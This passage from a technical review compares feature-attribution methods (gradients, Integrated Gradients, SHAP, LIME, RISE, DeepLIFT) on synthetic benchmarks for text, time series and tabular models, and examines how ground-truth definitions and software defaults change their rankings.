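| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The special-token reference replaces every token with the one the network uses for unknown words (LSTM) or hidden words (BERT).

The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but usually found only one of the two tokens on the LSTM. Its results also depended on how the user combined the derivatives into one score per token, a step that images and tables don't need. A token's embedding contains hundreds of numbers, each with its own derivative. The "vector length" is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, and it gave a precision of about 0.99 on BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the derivatives instead, positive and negative ones cancelled, and precision fell to between 0.41 and 0.44.

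On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference had the same precision as input times gradient, even with 1,000 steps. BERT standardises each token's vector before processing it, and standardising a shrunken vector gives back nearly the original one. The points on the line to zero may therefore become nearly identical, which could explain the result. Changing the reference improved the precision of Integrated Gradients, but it remained well below that of the gradient.

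Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient vector for checking BERT for simple shortcuts. It would work well for that, but it has no sign, so a developer can't use it to see which label a suspicious word favours.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) changes existing words instead of adding artificial ones. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The network has to identify the version. Only the altered words are associated with the label, so attribution to any other word counts as an error. In a harder variant, the researchers changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed the same in all three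 versions.

Integrated Gradients put the highest share of attribution on the altered words for every version of BERT, and LIME and GradientSHAP were also among the best. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder variant. Shares were lower there partly because fewer words count as correct. In the example sentence, three of the seven words count as correct in the easier variant and two in the harder one, so the share from evenly spread attribution would fall from 0.43 to 0.29.

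None of the methods tested on BERT did as well as a simple baseline that ignores the network and scores each word by its covariance with the label. The baseline has an advantage because the test counts words as correct if they are associated with the label. If BERT learned from old novels that "kitchen" suggests a woman, and still uses this clue when the word is not associated with the label, a faithful method should highlight "kitchen" but would lose points for doing so.

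Wilming and colleagues suspect that such biases explain part of the errors. Attributions were much better for a small network they trained from scratch on the balanced sentences, and input times gradient came close to the covariance scores. The small network differs from BERT in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bias. Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings also improved the attributions, which is better but still indirect evidence for their explanation.

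Surprisingly, Integrated Gradients came first here after doing poorly on BERT in the shortcut test. The two tests combine and score attributions differently. For instance, GECOBench rescales attributions to between 0 and 1, so unlike the trigger-word test, it doesn't penalise a wrong sign.

### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

Language models can also learn a rule from examples in the prompt. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attributions can identify the example that settled which rule applies. In one task, the prompt shows "aa" becoming "aaaa" and "hh" becoming "hhhh", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", rules out doubling. The model then has to answer for "i", where adding two letters gives "iii" and doubling gives "ii".

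The study fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. Each example's score was the sum of its token scores. The decisive example should have the highest score, or at least one of the two highest, because a model has to compare it with another example to identify the rule.

Erasing one example at a time worked best overall. Ye and colleagues erased each example by blocking the model's attention to its tokens, so they didn't have to choose replacement text. They call the result "somewhat obvious", because nobody can solve the task without the decisive example. The other examples are redundant, so erasing any one of them changes little. Ablation works best on tasks with this structure, which the trigger-word task shares.

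The size of the gradient often beat Integrated Gradients, as in the shortcut test on BERT. But the comparison was uneven. Ye and colleagues used erasure and the simpler gradient methods to explain the difference between the correct answer and the answer under the wrong rule, but used Integrated Gradients to explain only the probability of the correct answer, which also depends on examples that only show the format. They also kept Captum's default settings, including 50 integration steps, which may be too few for a language model.

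The gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, and no method was reliable across tasks and models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt, such as finding "g → 3" and answering 3.

### Outlines of birds as time series

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested perturbation-based methods on their time series made from the outlines of cartoon birds. The best one was RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced for images in 2018. It gives each feature the average output over the random masks that leave it visible:

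$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_m m_i\, f(x \odot m)}{\sum_m m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if mask $m$ keeps feature $i$ and 0 if the mask hides it, and $x \odot m$ is the masked input. For the earlier example $2a + 3bc$, using each of the eight masks once gives scores of 2.75 for $a$ and 2.5 for both $b$ and $c$. A fourth feature that the formula ignored would score 1.75, the average of all the outputs. RISE's scores are therefore useful for ranking features, but a positive score doesn't mean the model uses the feature.

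| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP, single time steps | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

RISE built its masks from a grid of 16 cells, so each cell covered about 80 steps in the longest series, which had 1,251 steps. Masks this coarse suit a ground truth based on removing whole wings and tails. But T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, also scores stretches of time, and its AUC was no better than chance.

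The similarity of 0.522 is close to what a map that gave every step the same score could get. If the correct importance were spread evenly over half the series, such a map would have a similarity of 0.5 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.69. RISE's AUC of 0.709 is better evidence that it found some of the right steps, since a constant map would get an AUC of 0.5.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it treats each time step as an independent feature, but LIME also scored single steps and did far better. They suggest the background data as another possible cause, because they used class averages instead of a larger set of real series.

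KernelSHAP's three scores also resemble those of a map with nearly all its attribution on a few time steps. If the correct importance were spread evenly over 600 steps, a map concentrated on four of them would have a similarity of 0.007. Recent versions of the SHAP software select at most ten features by default, which could produce such a map. So the result is strong evidence against running KernelSHAP this way on a thousand time steps, but weaker evidence against using Shapley values for time series.

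The classifier's low F1 score of 0.63 doesn't invalidate the ranking, but the test doesn't cover Integrated Gradients or any other gradient-based method.

### Many features at every time step

A larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), included gradient-based methods. It used 70 generated datasets in which 50 features vary over 50 time steps. In most of them, the label determines whether a constant is added to or subtracted from the values in a known block of features and time steps. The researchers trained several kinds of network and kept those with more than 95% accuracy. They tested ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, ablation and Shapley values estimated from random feature orders, but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

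The methods usually found the right time steps but failed to separate the informative features from the others within those steps. In many cases they did little better than random scores. The type of network mattered more than the method, and Ismail and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later reused the benchmark. It ranked Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP best on temporal convolutional networks, and found transformers the hardest to explain.

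A faithful method can have low recall on this benchmark because a network may need only a few of the informative values. In some datasets, more than 875 of the 2,500 values are informative. With ordinary Gaussian noise, each informative value has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up just three of them predicts the label correctly about 96% of the time. A network could ignore the rest, and a faithful method would then miss over 99% of the "correct" values. This redundancy doesn't explain the low precision, though. The features are independent of each other, so the uninformative ones in the same time step can't help a network cancel noise.

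When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary image network, the maps did pick out the informative features, so the task was possible with this data. The researchers call the exact cause of the failure an open question.

Their remedy first hides one time step at a time and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the time steps that matter, it then does the same for each feature and multiplies the two results. This raised the plain gradient's combined precision and recall score from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The improvement is modest, and the method requires many extra attribution maps for every prediction.

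### When one class is easier to explain

When a series has only one value per time step, there is no risk of mixing up features and times, but other difficulties remain. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid a pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, at a random place in 150 steps of noise. Both classes had the same pattern, but in one class it was twice as strong or twice as long. They explained the predictions of two kinds of network with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

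In seven of the eight datasets, the attributions located the stronger or longer pattern better than the weaker or shorter one. Baer and colleagues conclude that the methods really work better for one class. But a network can recognise the weaker class by the absence of a strong pattern, just as an image network can use the absence of a watermark. The evidence is then spread over the whole series, so a faithful method need not concentrate on the weak pattern.

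They also ran a version of the deletion test on the same attributions. Its scores correlated only weakly with the known answers, and the two often gave different results for which class had the better explanations.

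## How the definition of the right answer and the settings change the ranking

If a test's definition of the correct scores closely resembles the formula of one of the methods it compares, that method has an advantage. For example, in the test on tabular data by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, a feature's importance is the change in the network's output when the feature drops by 0.01.

Their network has three inputs and learned to predict whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

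$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

It was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.98. The six attribution methods did much less evenly:

| Method | Distribution similarity (higher is better) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
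| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

LORE generates artificial neighbours of the input and learns simple rules from them. Guidotti helped develop LORE and is also one of the researchers behind this test.

The gradient's result follows almost directly from the definition. For a small step,

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

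The factor 0.01 is the same for every feature, so it disappears when the tester rescales both sets of scores to add up to 1. The test therefore mostly compares the gradient with itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say similarities are generally higher on tables because the task is simple, but for the gradient, the definition of the right answer seems a better explanation.

The sum above shows how far this definition can be from the others. At (1, 0.5, 0.5), with a zero reference, the shares are:

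| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (drop of 0.01) | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Gradient | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value | 65% | 23% | 12% |

The first sine curve is at its peak, so lowering $x_1$ slightly barely changes the sum, although $x_1$ supplies about two-thirds of it. The gradient and Integrated Gradients, both computed exactly, would score 0.99 and 0.36 on the test's similarity measure.

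LIME's last place also depends on how the researchers ran it. They switched features off by setting them to zero, which is a large change. LIME can instead make small random changes and return slopes, and that version would probably have done much better here.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from their three tests that different families of methods suit different kinds of data. But their definition of importance also changed with the data. On silhouettes and time series, it was the effect of removing a whole wing or tail, while on tables it was the effect of a tiny change to an input. The gradient's AUC on silhouettes was no better than chance, and its near-perfect result on tables may be due more to the definition used there than to the kind of data.

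### One function under three ground truths

The earlier example, $f(a, b, c) = 2a + 3bc$, shows this dependence exactly. Three reasonable ground truths are the local slope, the drop in output when one feature goes to zero, and the Shapley value relative to zero. At (1, 1, 1), the first two give the same scores because every feature is 1 and the function is linear in each feature separately, but their scores differ when $b$ is doubled.

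| Ground truth | Correct scores at (1, 1, 1) | Correct scores at (1, 2, 1) | Methods with no error at either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | (2, 3, 3) | (2, 3, 6) | Gradient |
| Removal of one feature | (2, 3, 3) | (2, 6, 6) | Ablation, input times gradient |
| Shapley value | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 3, 3) | Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, unweighted linear fit |

At (1, 1, 1), the gradient, input times gradient and ablation are perfect under the first two definitions and have a mean squared error of 1.5 under the third, the Shapley definition. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are perfect under the third and have an error of 1.5 under the first two. The most important feature also depends on the definition, since $a$ ranks first under the Shapley definition and last under the other two.

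At (1, 2, 1), the best method depends on the definition of the right answer. Ablation has no error under the removal definition and an error of 6 under the Shapley definition, while the Shapley value has an error of 6 under the removal definition and none under its own. LIME can do well under either, depending on its kernel width. With equal weights for all masks, it returns (2, 3, 3), the right answer under the Shapley definition. As the kernel narrows, its scores approach (2, 6, 6), the right answer under the removal definition.

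Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues used a fourth definition of the right answer, the degree of responsibility, in their test on logical formulae. Their own method, which searches for responsibility, ranked first.

### Shapley values as the ground truth

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, scored the same attributions in five ways to avoid depending on one definition. Their test suite, XAI-Bench, draws the features from a known distribution, usually a Gaussian in which every pair of features has the same correlation. This lets them calculate the expected output given any subset of the features, which they could only estimate roughly on real data. They use the resulting conditional Shapley values as one ground truth.

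The table shows four of the five measures for a neural network trained on a sum of curves, with a correlation of 0.5 between features. The first two measures are correlations with the ground truth. Monotonicity measures whether changes in the output follow the ranking as features are added one by one. Infidelity is the same prediction error that Dejl and colleagues measured.

| Method | Shapley values | Single removals | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
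|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, so its first place in the first column is unsurprising. MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to selected neighbours, ranks first on infidelity. Liu and colleagues proposed none of these methods, but they chose one of SHAPR's settings from four candidates and left most of the others at their defaults.

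The ranking changes most for breakDown, which adds features greedily according to their effect on the output. It ranks last on Shapley values and first on monotonicity. But random scores beat LIME on monotonicity, and the standard deviations are around 0.02, so this measure barely separates good attributions from bad ones.

In their synthetic version of a real wine dataset, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. They generated 11 features with the same covariances as the real ones, labelled each artificial wine by comparing it with similar real wines, and trained a decision tree. SHAPR again matched the Shapley values best, with a correlation of 0.945. But on a measure that removes the top features and retrains the model, SHAPR came last with 0.549, below random scores at 0.698. MAPLE came first on that measure with 0.818, after ranking fourth on Shapley values.

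Correlation between features also makes the definitions of the right answer disagree more. Liu and colleagues found that LIME's agreement with the effects of removing single features fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. Their test removes a feature by replacing its value with the one expected given the other features. At a correlation of 0.99, the replacement is nearly the same as the original value, so the "correct" effect depends on the small difference between the two. LIME isn't designed to measure that effect, so part of its decline may reflect a change in what the test measures.

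### Input times gradient as the ground truth

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes both a benchmark and one of the five methods it compares. The method adjusts input times gradient using information from the training data:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ for each training row and average the products $gg^\top$ into a matrix $M$.
2. Keep only the main directions of $M$, those whose eigenvalue exceeds 1% of the largest.
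3. Multiply the gradient of the row under study by $M$, then multiply each entry by the feature's difference from its average.

For $2a + 3bc$, suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $M$ is diagonal with entries 4, 9 and 9, and the scores at (1, 1, 1) are (8, 27, 27). Rescaled to sum to 1, they are (0.13, 0.44, 0.44), compared with (0.25, 0.38, 0.38) for plain input times gradient. The method exaggerates the importance of features whose slopes are large across the training data.

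The benchmark has three tasks, each with 20 features, three classes and 5,000 rows. Each class has a formula, and the label is the class whose formula gives the highest value after noise is added. In the linear task, a feature's correct score is its weight times its difference from its average. In the other two tasks, whose formulas contain curves and products, the correct score is the input times the gradient of the true formula. This counts products twice. For $x_0x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1, 1), the correct scores give each feature a third of the total, while the Shapley value gives half to $x_2$ and a quarter to each of the others.

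The first three columns show the rank correlation with the correct scores. The last shows how much attribution went to irrelevant features in the products task.

| Method | Linear | Curves | Products | Share on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
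| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

Plain input times gradient came last or close to last on every task, even though its definition closely resembles that of the ground truth. The ground truth uses the slopes of the formula, but the methods had to explain trained networks, whose slopes can be quite different. On the two harder tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly, including those with labels changed by noise, but only about 85% of the test rows. They had memorised noise, probably by using irrelevant features.

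Katakam leaves out misclassified rows because the network may have used features outside the formula there, but it may have done so on correctly classified rows too. A faithful method should then give those features some attribution. AGOP-IxG averages over the training data, which may smooth out the network's use of those features and bring the scores closer to the formula and further from the network. The test therefore gives good evidence that AGOP-IxG helps to recover the formula, but weaker evidence that it explains the network.

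A third measure, the overlap between the top features, has a low maximum in the products task. The test compares the six highest-scoring features, but the formula for the first class uses only three. If the ground truth comes from the formula for one class, as it does in the linear task, three of its top six features have a score of zero and are chosen arbitrarily. AGOP-IxG's overlap of 0.521, the best of the five, may be close to the maximum.

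### The same quantity from 25 or 250 model runs

KernelSHAP and the random-order method both estimate Shapley values, as *An in-depth analysis of KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP* (2025) describes, but KernelSHAP did far worse in Lee and colleagues' tests.

The default settings probably explain the gap. Captum's *KernelShap* page gives the default as 25 runs of the model in one place and 50 further down, and the source code confirms 25. The default on Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page is also 25, but it counts random orders of the features. Each order of ten features takes ten runs, so the random-order method gets about 250. XAI-Units' *Quickstart* shows that the suite runs Captum's methods at their defaults unless the user changes them, so the published comparison probably gave the random-order method about ten times as many runs as KernelShap.

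KernelSHAP has to fit one coefficient per feature and an intercept. With ten features, that is 11 unknowns from 25 runs, and with 20 features, 21 unknowns. The errors on hand-built networks fit this account:

| Task | Inputs | KernelSHAP | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling features | 20 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| AND | 10 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| A switch that changes a weight | 10 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
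| Weighted sum | 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cancelling features, *Quickstart* example | 6 | 0.045 | 0.031 |

On the weighted sum, KernelSHAP has no error because a linear function fits any set of masks perfectly, and 25 masks are enough to determine the coefficients. On cancelling features, its error almost disappears when the number of inputs falls from 20 to 6. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the example in XAI-Units' documentation also uses different random data and a different rate of cancellation.

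The documentation of the original SHAP package gives an automatic setting of 2,048 runs plus two per feature, or 2,068 for ten features, which is about twice the number of possible masks. A test with this package could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about KernelSHAP with the same method, network and ground truth. Lundberg and Lee found KernelSHAP more accurate than random orders when both used the same number of runs.

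In a test on language models, Lee and colleagues found the random-order method about ten times slower than the others and used only 100 samples for it instead of 1,000. Because extra runs take time, a user with a fixed budget needs to know the error per model run, which a comparison at default settings doesn't measure.

The number of features determines how much a low setting matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also used 25 runs for KernelSHAP in their test on tabular data, but that test had three features, so there were only six masks between empty and full. 25 random draws include all six more than 90% of the time. KernelSHAP's similarity was 0.601, close to the 0.642 of Integrated Gradients, which used 50 steps. Most of the gap between KernelSHAP and the gradient, which scored 0.980, must therefore come from the definition of the right answer.

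Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, using a design meant to separate the effect of each version's definition from the effect of how its scores are computed. For each version, they trained a model to predict the scores directly, using the same procedure and budget. They checked these predictions against KernelSHAP with many samples. For the version with a zero reference, the two agreed on the most important feature in about 90% of cases. Differences between the versions could then come mainly from how each one defines an absent feature.

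### A software fault that trained networks hid

DeepLIFT's large error on features that affect every class equally came from Captum, which, as described earlier, subtracted the average contribution across classes from the wrong scores. Suppose such a feature adds 1 to each of three class scores. DeepLIFT correctly finds a contribution of 1 to any one class, and subtracting the average, which is also 1, leaves 0. Lee and colleagues measured the mean squared attribution of the irrelevant features in three ways:

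| What DeepLIFT explained | Error on hand-built networks |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, Captum's default | 62.9 |
| Class scores, no subtraction | 0.991 |
| Class scores, with subtraction | 0.000 |

The first figure, 62.9, had a standard deviation of 80.5 over five trials, so one or two of the networks probably produced most of the error. Anyone who judged DeepLIFT by that figure would have rejected a method that is perfect on this task.

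On trained networks, the same faulty DeepLIFT software had an error of 0.002, lower than that of Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP. A test using only trained networks would have ranked DeepLIFT near the top without revealing the fault.

### Do results on small models carry over?

The usual objection to all these tests is that networks with ten inputs and hand-set weights are not used in real applications. Lee and colleagues accept that performance on such networks may not represent performance in practice. Liu and colleagues write that there is "almost certainly a gap" between their synthetic data and real data, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

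In Katakam's results, AGOP-IxG ranked first on the synthetic tasks but last on census income data, in a test that deletes the top features and retrains the network. Plain input times gradient, among the worst on the synthetic tasks, came second. However, all five methods were within 1.7% of each other. The retraining test is also an indirect check, and it scores an average feature ranking for the whole dataset, while the synthetic tasks score explanations of individual predictions. The reversal shows that the synthetic ranking can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, but it doesn't show which ranking is right.

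Lee and colleagues reply that only a hand-built network is guaranteed to work as its designer intended. They add that their tasks isolate behaviour that also occurs in real models, such as features cancelling each other out. They compare the tasks to unit tests, which programmers use to check each part of a program. A program that passes its unit tests may still fail in use, but one that fails basic tests needs fixing before anyone uses it.

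This reply is convincing when the failure is a software fault, as with DeepLIFT, or when the aim is to refute a claim that a method works on every model. It is less convincing as a guide to how often a failure will occur. On cancelling features, for example, the error of Integrated Gradients was about two-thirds lower on trained networks than on hand-built ones. The failure is real and its cause is known, but researchers would have to test a large language model or a medical image network directly to learn how often it occurs in that model.

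Success on a simple task is weak evidence that a method will work on a large network. Almost every method was exact on a weighted sum, where slopes, removals and Shapley values all give the same contributions and 25 model runs are enough to estimate them. A large network has interactions and far more inputs, so the choice of definition and the quality of the estimate both matter.

Liu and colleagues try to narrow the gap by imitating real datasets, such as the wine data. Their artificial data were fairly close to the real data, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.20 on average for the features and 0.23 for the labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The explanations were also similar for models trained on the real and the artificial data. Imitating a dataset makes the test more relevant to it, but their method reproduces only pairwise correlations between features, so it can miss more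 complicated dependencies.

They also recommend testing a new method with people before anyone relies on it, because a correct attribution may still not help its reader. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared standard measures with reviewers' responses on lending, health and fraud data. The measures, such as the deletion test and how few features an explanation concentrates on, poorly predicted whether reviewers found an explanation clear or felt confident in their decision.
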